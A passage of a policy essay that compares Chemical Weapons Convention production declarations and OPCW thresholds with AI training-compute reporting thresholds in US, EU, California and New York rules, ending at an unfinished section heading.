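# Chemical Production Declarations as a Precedent for Reporting AI Training Compute

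## How chemical plants and AI training runs are reported

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a 1993 treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, that bans chemical weapons and requires member states to report on their civilian chemical industries so that others can check compliance. A firm whose plant makes more than a set tonnage of certain chemicals reports to its government. The government reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, which may inspect the plant. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules for artificial intelligence that also impose duties on a firm once a measurable quantity exceeds a threshold. For AI the quantity is either the computation used to train a model or the computing power of machines that could train one. The first of these AI rules lasted less than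 fifteen months, and the newest has yet to take effect.

### The ban, and why it reaches ordinary factories

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text of the treaty, requires each member state never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The same applies to precursors, which are ingredients that react at any stage to form a toxic chemical. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

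The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by intent and amount. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but plastics makers now use it in bulk, so a treaty could not simply outlaw it. Article VI lets states make and trade toxic chemicals for peaceful ends, but requires them to place the relevant chemicals and plants under verification, which means reports and, for some sites, inspections.

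The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents and their immediate precursors, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with some industrial use, and Schedule 3 holds those that industry makes on a large scale. The Convention also covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals (most compounds of carbon) in quantity, even if they have never handled a listed substance. The OPCW calls these plants other chemical production facilities, or OCPFs. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a guide for firms from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Convention includes them because they are capable of producing scheduled chemicals with close links to weapons agents.

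### The thresholds

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. In general, any facility that makes more than 100 grams of them a year must declare itself and accept systematic inspection.

For everything else, a site must report under the Convention if it exceeds the declaration threshold, and the OPCW may also inspect it if it exceeds the inspection threshold. Quantities in the table are per year for a single plant site.

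| Category | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred chemical (the incapacitating agent BZ) | more than 1 kg produced, processed or consumed | more than 10 kg | any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A (amiton, PFIB) | more than 100 kg produced, processed or consumed | more than 1 tonne | any of the past three, or the next |
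| Schedule 2, part B | more than 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed | more than 10 tonnes | any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 3 | more than 30 tonnes of one chemical produced | more than 200 tonnes in total, adding up the chemicals above 30 tonnes | the past year, or the next |
| OCPF, unlisted organic chemicals | more than 200 tonnes produced in total | the same 200 tonnes | the past year |
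| OCPF, chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant | more than 200 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant | the past year |

*Thresholds*, a page for Indian firms from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the inspection threshold as generally ten times the declaration threshold. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 chemicals, but a little under seven for Schedule 3 chemicals and for plants making organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. For bulk producers of other organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same, so every site that must report is open to inspection.

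Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) also supply most of the reports. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the number of declared and inspectable US facilities at about 600, of which only about 75 dealt with scheduled chemicals. The rest were OCPFs, the category furthest from weapons, whose link to the ban is that somebody might convert the plants to weapons production.

### From the firm to The Hague

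The treaty binds states, but they depend on their firms for the information they must report. Article VII therefore requires every member to pass penal legislation that extends the ban to people and companies on its territory, and to set up a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. In practice, this office or a ministry working with it also collects the reports from industry.

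Britain's National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The department's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain that the process begins with a notice, which legally obliges the firm to respond by a set date. Missing the date without reasonable excuse is an offence, and so is knowingly giving false information. The firm responds by filling in an electronic form. For a Schedule 2 site, the form covers the address, owner and operator, and each plant and its production capacity. For every declarable chemical, the firm also reports how much the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported that year, for what purpose, and with which countries it traded. Much of the site information is pre-filled.

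Firms below the declaration threshold still contribute to reporting, because each state must also declare national totals for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, including imports and exports by country. Britain sets no minimum for these totals, so even small users send in figures. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 253 organisations contributed to the totals in 2025. That year, nine organisations filed a past declaration for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3, one for Schedule 1 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. The department deals with roughly 350 organisations a year under the Act.

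The United States has a similar practice. Firms that only import or export listed chemicals report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which combines their figures into a national total and does not forward company details to The Hague.

The National Authority then compiles the declarations and sends them to the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. Britain does this through the OPCW's online Secure Information Exchange. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains how to complete the forms, and its latest revision added a flowchart for working out whether a substance is a discrete organic chemical. The regime was by then a quarter of a century old, which suggests that its apparently simple categories are hard to apply.

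Other governments can see much of the declared data. The Secretariat gives any member state that asks the lists of declared sites, with their names, locations and main activities. If the Secretariat has doubts about a state's compliance and cannot settle them with that state, it must inform the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The Council can ask the state to correct the problem, and in grave and urgent cases it must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

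### The yearly cycle

A new member makes its initial declaration within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it. The annual past declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due within 90 days of that year's end. The annual declaration of anticipated activities covers the year ahead and is due at least 90 days before that year begins for Schedule 1, and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. If a firm plans extra Schedule 2 or 3 activity after the annual declaration, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. For OCPFs, states declare only past activities.

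Governments set earlier deadlines for firms than their own, which leaves time to compile the national declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide gives 28 February for past activities and 3 September for anticipated ones. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 to The Hague on 18 March 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 on 20 August (Schedule 1) and 23 September (Schedules 2 and 3).

Declarations are less detailed for less dangerous chemicals. A Schedule 2 site declares exact totals and its production capacity. A Schedule 3 site declares its output only as a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. For an OCPF, the state gives the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and one of three very broad production ranges, the highest of which is above 10,000 tonnes. Forecasting also takes a Schedule 3 producer little effort, because the forecast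 is given as a range too.

### Measuring AI training

AI developers train a model by running an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps on specialised chips. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

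Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run that produces the base model, while the EU's rules also count later work such as fine-tuning.

A computing cluster is a set of networked AI chips that can work on one job. The first American rule defined a reportable cluster as machines in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would reach the reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about eleven and a half days. It would reach 10^25 in 28 hours. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer, but anyone who owns a reportable cluster can produce a reportable model.

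### The American federal rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold in any country's rules. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were developing powerful general models, or had shown an intent to do so, had to report continuously on planned and current training, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

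Until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also directed the Secretary to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines for large training runs.

The chemical regime has no close counterpart to the duty to report computing clusters. A chemical plant must be declared because of its output, either past or, for scheduled chemicals, expected. Schedule 2 plants also report their capacity, but capacity alone does not trigger a declaration, so an idle plant that could make thousands of tonnes of unlisted chemicals files nothing. Under the American order, possessing the machines was enough to require a report, so the duty applied at an earlier stage than the Convention's does.

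Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It then proposed a standing rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the following six months. Chemical declarations also cover past and anticipated activities, but are much less frequent. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to file seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, with the network speed raised to 300 gigabits per second.

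The rule was still only a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule when he took office in January 2025.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order showed that compute reporting is administratively workable, even though nobody tested its accuracy against a developer trying to evade it. That seems generous, because the government only ran one survey of companies it already knew about and drafted a rule. It never ran a regular reporting cycle like the one chemical firms complete every spring, and a survey of known companies couldn't show whether unknown developers would have come forward unprompted.

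President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and does not restore the compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary. Developers may ask the government to assess a model under development, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

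### The European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the lowest general threshold of the group. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one usable for a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then treats the model as posing systemic risk. According to Ansari, the provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

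Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its training compute. A chemical firm has no similar option, because a plant that made 31 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical is declarable even if its customers are harmless. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

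In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold. Its successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as "large" developers and have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

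New York's RAISE Act became similar to California's law after it was amended. The original version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue threshold, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The Act will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will write the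 detailed rules and enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The Act applies from 1 January 2027.

Both states use compute to decide which developers the law covers, but the duties are mostly about safety plans and accidents. Neither requires anything like a yearly report of how much computation each developer used. Of all these rules, the Commerce Department's proposal most resembled a chemical declaration.

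### One level of reporting or two

More fundamentally, chemical reports go from the firm to its state and then to an international body, while compute reports go only to the state. No government that has set a compute threshold is obliged to report the training runs on its territory to anyone abroad.

In the EU, AI providers notify the Commission directly. Although the Commission is not a national government, it acts as the regulator for a single market, and no outside body receives or checks a declaration from the EU itself.

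Under the Convention, governments must declare chemical activity to the OPCW, whereas the American compute order required no international reporting. Each government is responsible for its declaration, so if a firm fails to report, the state's declaration is incomplete and other states can raise the matter. Importing and exporting countries each declare the same trade, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. Foreign inspectors can visit plants. The duty to report also does not depend on who is in office. A president ended the American compute order with a signature, but a government that wanted to stop declaring chemicals would have to break the treaty or withdraw from it, which requires 90 days' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council.

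Ansari reviews several proposals for a second, international level of oversight, including an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and finds them all at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. He also points out that the EU, the United States under Order 14110 and Britain, whose arrangements are voluntary, have all relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. The chemical regime also starts with self-reporting, but it adds a government with powers of prosecution and an inspectorate that answers to other states.

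The gap also limits what we can learn about compute reporting from chemical statistics. Nearly everything the OPCW publishes concerns governments' reports to it, so its numbers count states that filed or sites that inspectors visited. Today's compute rules more closely resemble the earlier step, in which firms report to their governments. The evidence on that step comes from national reports like Britain's, which counts organisations. When a state's declaration reaches the OPCW late, a firm may have ignored its notice or a ministry may have been short of staff, and the OPCW's figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

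## Setting and revising the thresholds

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention made three choices about who must report. They set lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. They usually put the declaration threshold below the inspection threshold, so that some sites report without facing inspectors. They also added a catch-all tier, the other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), for plants that handle no listed chemicals. All three choices rely on tonnages that date from 1993, whereas governments that set compute thresholds picked a quantity that grows several-fold every year.

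### What each tier catches

The 200-tonne threshold for most unlisted organic chemicals is two million times the 100-gram threshold for Schedule 1. The OPCW (2025) counted the facilities in each tier at the end of 2024. Eighty of the 193 member states had at least one such facility.

| Tier | Declarable facilities | Open to inspection | Share open to inspection | States with declarable facilities |
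|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 100% | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 50% | 37 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 94% | 35 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 96% | 80 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 92% | 80 |

The catch-all tier accounts for 84% of all declarable facilities, a similar share to the one in the United States in 2006.

The share of declared sites that fall between the two thresholds differs widely from tier to tier. For Schedule 2, where the upper threshold is ten times the lower, half the declared sites fall in between. For Schedule 3 the ratio is nearly seven, yet only 26 of 400 sites do, presumably because firms that make these bulk chemicals at all tend to make far more than 200 tonnes. The number of sites in the lighter category therefore depends on the sizes of the sites as well as the ratio, and a regulator may not know those sizes until the first declarations arrive.

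The OPCW also learns about sites that are large enough to declare but too small to inspect, and can see when one grows towards the inspection threshold. Thirteen of the 37 states with Schedule 2 sites have none large enough to inspect, so without the lower threshold their Schedule 2 industries would not appear in the site declarations.

The national totals cover even smaller users. In Britain in 2025, there were 76 past declarations, while 253 organisations supplied only figures for the national totals. Those figures also give the government a list of users that might later cross a threshold.

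The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also publishes the number of British declarers for every year since 1997. Declarers of unlisted organic chemicals peaked at 153 in 1998 and fell to 66 in 2025. Schedule 3 declarers fell from 14 to none over the same years. Schedule 2 declarers rose from nine in 1997 to 19 in 2013, then fell back to nine. The thresholds stayed the same throughout, so the numbers most likely fell because Britain makes fewer bulk chemicals, although the counts don't rule out that some plants cut output to stay below a threshold.

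### Tonnage as a measure of danger

The declaration rules sort listed chemicals by risk mainly through the schedules, and use tonnage only to separate large users from small ones. For unlisted chemicals, the rules rely almost entirely on tonnage to sort by risk. The only adjustment is a lower threshold for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

In *Verification* (2015), a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that what matters about an OCPF is its technical characteristics. Plants that make insecticides or herbicides are often versatile, and their owners could readily convert them to make scheduled chemicals. Plants that make urea or methanol offer few such possibilities, however large they are.

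The advisers also found plants that the thresholds miss. A growing number of facilities make organic chemicals in small volumes. Some make highly active drug ingredients, such as powerful opioids like etorphine or toxins that doctors use against cancer. The advisers thought these might be highly relevant to the Convention's purpose. A plant can supply the market for such a drug with far less than 30 tonnes a year, so its owner may have nothing to declare.

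The advisers' proposals dealt mainly with the large plants. They wanted the OPCW's governing bodies to exempt makers of methanol, urea, formaldehyde, the petrol additive MTBE, soap made from fatty acids, and some food and drink. An exempt plant would have to declare itself if it started making something else. The OPCW already exempts plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, as well as the production of polymers. Among the plants that still had to declare, the advisers wanted inspectors to concentrate on the most relevant product groups. For makers of perfumes, cosmetics, starches or glues, the Secretariat would first use outside information to judge whether a visit was worthwhile.

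For the small drug plants, the advisers only recommended that the Board and the member states look at the thresholds again. Nine years later, in 2024, highly active drug ingredients were still on the agenda of the member states' informal consultations, according to the OPCW's annual report. The exemptions don't seem to have removed many plants from the regime, because the number of declared OCPFs was slightly higher at the end of 2024 than when the advisers reported.

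The advisers wanted to keep using tonnage to determine which plants report. They proposed using knowledge of the product and the process to choose which plants to inspect.

### Computation as a measure of capability

Compute thresholds resemble the OCPF tier more than the schedules because they apply to any general-purpose model, whatever its use. Of all compute rules, the revoked Executive Order 14110 came closest to the chemical practice of setting stricter thresholds for riskier material, because it set a lower threshold for biological models.

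Many supporters of compute thresholds make only modest claims for them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial measure for identifying models that need further evaluation. It also notes that better data, better optimisation and new model designs can all raise capability without more computation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) is more critical. It describes the 10^26 threshold as arbitrary and argues that limits on FLOP may not capture the models that pose a risk, partly because developers have found ways to train efficiently on limited hardware.

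Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, has measured how closely compute and capability are related while filling gaps in its data. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch fits a curve relating compute to scores on standard tests for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of the others. When Epoch tested the method on known models left out of the fit, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

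An error of that size still allows a regulator to tell very large models from small ones, but it can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but its test scores matched those expected of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much.

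Algorithmic progress makes this worse. Newer methods get better results from the same computation, so the models just below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. For this reason, Epoch fitted its curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for gains in efficiency, but a regulator would first have to agree with developers on how large the gains are.

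Two newer techniques further weaken the link between training compute and capability. In reinforcement learning, developers train a finished base model further by rewarding good answers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came from further training of DeepSeek-V3, so a rule that counts only the base run counts the same compute for both. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also use extra computation at run time to work through a problem before they answer, and training compute doesn't include this. Epoch doesn't apply its test-score method to such reasoning models, because the relationship between scores and training compute may differ for them.

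Under the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The OPCW has no comparable power over a small drug plant. Its member states would have to lower the tonnage threshold for everyone, or one of them would have to request a challenge inspection of that site.

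### How the chemical lists change

Article XV of the Convention provides two procedures for changing the treaty. To amend the main text, member states must hold a conference at which none of them votes against the amendment, and then ratify it. A faster procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, which contain the schedules and the tonnages. All changes to the schedules follow this faster procedure.

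Under the faster procedure, a member state sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within a further 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of it. If a member does object, the decision passes to the yearly Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote.

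Members first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, had poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a Novichok. Soviet chemists had developed this family of nerve agents, and the schedules did not name them. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding agents of this type, and Russia made a separate proposal. The Conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019. Schedule 1 gained four entries, which took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

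The additions barely affected the number of firms that report, since these agents have almost no commercial use. Changing a tonnage threshold would affect far more firms, and members have not changed any. The 2015 advisers and the British department's 2026 report both give the same thresholds for unlisted organic chemicals, 200 and 30 tonnes, that the negotiators set in 1993.

A fixed tonnage threshold has been workable because the industry changes slowly. States had declared 4,417 OCPFs by the end of April 2015 and 4,617 by the end of 2024, a rise of under 5% in almost ten years, although closed plants may have been counted differently in the two totals.

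### A threshold that models outgrow

Training compute changes much faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year, in line with the past trend, or tenfold about every 18 months. The faster chemical procedure takes about 14 months if each step uses its full time and nobody objects. In that time the largest training run would grow nearly sixfold.

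At this pace, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI found 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. By May 2025 it had found at least 324, though better searching may explain part of that rise. Descriptions of thresholds also go out of date quickly. In March 2025 the recommendations on intolerable risk still described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier, a month after xAI had released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

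Epoch lists 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25. The earliest is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the latest are from about mid-2025. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch marks the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative.

These are estimates of undisclosed numbers, and many are close to the threshold. Epoch gives a figure for 25 of the 33 models, and 11 of those figures are below 2.2 × 10^25. It includes the other eight, such as o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on their performance and their developers' resources. It also lists 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25 but can't confidently exclude. A chemical firm, by comparison, knows its own tonnage and must declare it.

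Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold. They took 296 models released between 2017 and 2023, drawn from Epoch's database, and projected that the world's total computation for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that publicly released models would account for 40% of that total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. They divided this computation between large and small models in the same proportions as in the past.

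"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). It also forecasts that each year will add more models above these thresholds than the year before.

Epoch, also extrapolating from its own database, forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median forecast for the start of 2030 is over 200. Epoch counts a model and any variants its developer later trains from it as one, so a law that treats variants separately would cover more models.

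Existing counts are not yet enough to test these forecasts. Kumar and Manning started from about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Epoch's list gives similar counts, but it draws on the same data and stops in mid-2025. Later evidence is indirect. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. That August the Commission confirmed it had sent its first information requests under the new rules. More than 30 providers received one, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Commission has not published the list of recipients, and some may have no model above 10^25.

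The counts also differ from the number of models the EU would regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate models available only outside the EU, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on its own duties, which would add to the total.

The EU can revise its threshold much more quickly than the OPCW's members can revise theirs. Under the AI Act, the Commission must update the figure when technology requires it. It does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission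 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. As of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change, though experts and member governments had urged one.

So a fast procedure has not produced a fast revision, and disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold may be part of the reason. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral had two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, and both would have fallen below a threshold of 3 × 10^25. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because it makes smaller models more capable, but a regulator who looks only at the number of models above the threshold will want to raise it.

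Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule applied, because that would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival may keep secret. Older models would also drop out as the largest run grew, even though they would be as capable as before.

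### A two-tier rule for compute

In principle, the Schedule 2 design is easy to apply to AI training compute. For example, a developer might have to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and models above 10^26 might also face close scrutiny, such as outside testing or an audit. The notice threshold would be one tenth of the scrutiny threshold.

| Date | Notice threshold, 10^25 | Scrutiny threshold, 10^26 |
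|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates | 33 models, 12 developers | 2 models, 2 developers |
| End of 2026, projected | a little over 60 models | about 30 models (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning forecast | 165 models (103 to 306) | 81 models (45 to 148) |

The projection for notices at the end of 2026 assumes steady percentage growth from Kumar and Manning's starting count to their 2028 median. The scrutiny figure is Epoch's forecast for the start of 2027. The two figures come from different methods, so their ratio is only rough.

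Under this rule, ten of the 12 developers would only have had to send a notice in mid-2025: Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and Zhipu. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI and Google would have escaped scrutiny unless one of their models without an estimate was above 10^26. If the thresholds stay fixed, the share of models requiring a notice that also face scrutiny would rise to about half by 2028, almost the same share as for Schedule 2 chemical sites today.

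Processing the notices would be a small burden for a government. The top of Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 is 306 models worldwide, fewer than the roughly 350 organisations that Britain's National Authority deals with every year. But auditing 81 frontier models would take far more expert staff than processing 81 forms.

The EU already has a lower tier of a sort. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough marker for a general-purpose model, whose provider must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. That is one hundredth of the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold, and Epoch's figures suggest that it covered about ten times as many models in 2025. But providers below 10^25 don't have to notify the Commission, so regulators don't get a list of who is approaching the higher threshold.

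A notice threshold at one tenth of the higher threshold should also give warning. A developer whose largest model grew at the trend rate would take about 18 months to get from one to the other. But xAI took only about six months to go from Grok-2, at 3.0 × 10^25, to Grok-3, at 15 times as much, and a well-funded newcomer could pass both thresholds with its first model. In such cases, a notice filed after training would come too late. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have handled them better because companies would also have reported their plans.

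## Deciding what counts toward a threshold

A two-tier rule works only if every developer adds up its compute in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 with fixed tonnage thresholds but without full rules for calculating a plant's tonnage. Its members settled some of those rules within three weeks, but one took more than twelve years and another was still unsettled in 2022. In the meantime, governments applied their own interpretations, and some left whole types of factory out of their declarations.

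The handbook that the OPCW issues to governments reprints the members' decisions with their dates.

| Question | Outcome | Time since April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| How to add up the plants on one site | Rules agreed, May 1997 | under three weeks |
| Do polymers count as organic chemicals? | No, May 1997 | under three weeks |
| Do biological processes count, for scheduled chemicals? | Yes, December 1997 | seven months |
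| Mixtures containing Schedule 2 part B or Schedule 3 chemicals | 30% or less doesn't count, May 2000 | three years |
| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals made and used up in one process | Stable ones count, November 2004 | seven and a half years |
| Mixtures containing Schedule 2 part A chemicals | 1% or less doesn't count, December 2009 | twelve and a half years |
| Do biological processes count, for unlisted organic chemicals? | No decision by January 2022 | over 24 years |

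### Mixtures

Firms often handle listed chemicals in diluted form. For mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, the treaty requires a declaration only if the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery pose a risk to the treaty's aims. It leaves the concentration cut-off to later guidelines, so governments began without a common one.

In May 2000 the Conference of the States Parties set the concentration cut-off at 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals and for part B of Schedule 2, which contains ingredients for weapons. It gave governments until January 2002 to apply the rule. For part A, which contains toxic chemicals such as BZ, it asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board for advice. The board reported in early 2001, but members still had no rule in 2008, when a review conference noted this "with concern". Members agreed on one in December 2009. Under that rule, a mixture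 doesn't count if it contains 1% or less of a part A chemical, or if it contains between 1% and 10% and the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold.

If a mixture's concentration is above the cut-off, firms count only the weight of the listed chemical, so 12 tonnes of a 65% solution count as 7.8 tonnes. At or below the cut-off they count nothing, so a small change in concentration can make a large difference to the total. A thousand tonnes of a 30% Schedule 3 mixture count as zero, even though they contain 300 tonnes of the chemical, ten times the declaration threshold. The same quantity at 31% counts as 310 tonnes.

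The cut-off also exposed a gap in the definitions. Under the treaty, purification counts as "processing", which states don't declare for Schedule 3 chemicals. A plant could therefore make a chemical at 25% strength, concentrate it on site and have nothing to report. In October 2003 members decided that production includes purification and similar steps within the same plant.

Countries don't all apply the agreed limits in the same way. For national totals, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a flat 1% limit for part A chemicals, without the OPCW's exemption for small quantities in mixtures of up to 10%. A British firm may therefore report a small quantity in a 5% mixture that the OPCW would let it leave out.

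### What counts as making a chemical

Article II of the Convention defines production as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction". Industry also uses microbes and enzymes to make chemicals such as antibiotics and amino acids. In December 1997 members decided that making a scheduled chemical through a biological process counts as production.

For unlisted organic chemicals the treaty uses a different phrase, "produced by synthesis", and doesn't define it. Some states therefore exempted plants that use biological methods. The Scientific Advisory Board recommended that the phrase cover any process designed to form a chemical. The OPCW's 2015 working group on verification agreed, explaining that chemistry and biology are hard to separate when a microbe makes a compound that chemists then purify, or when an enzyme speeds up an otherwise ordinary reaction. An earlier group of advisers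 had estimated that about 10% of chemical production by volume would use biological processes by 2020. The 2022 handbook's collection of decisions still contains no ruling on the question.

A different problem arose because, under a 1997 decision, isolating a toxin from a natural source can count as producing it. Castor beans contain ricin, a Schedule 1 toxin, so a literal reading could have placed castor oil mills in the Convention's strictest tier. Members took up the question in December 1997, sought scientific advice, convened experts and decided in May 2000 that the mills need not report.

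### Chemicals used up on the spot

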